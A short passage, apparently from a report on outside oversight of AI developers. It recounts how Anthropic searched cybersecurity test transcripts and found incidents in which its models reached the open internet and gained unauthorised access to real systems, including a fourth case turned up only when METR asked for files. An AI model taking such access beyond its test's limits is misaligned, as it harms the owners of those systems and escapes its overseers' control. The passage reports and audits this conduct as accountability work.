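Outsiders had a more traceable effect when they asked for evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where its models had reached the open internet, and disclosed three incidents in which the models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff found transcripts that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

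Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as these four. The company had already searched once and published the results, so it had little obvious reason to search again until an outsider asked to see the files. It might still have found the missing transcripts eventually without METR.
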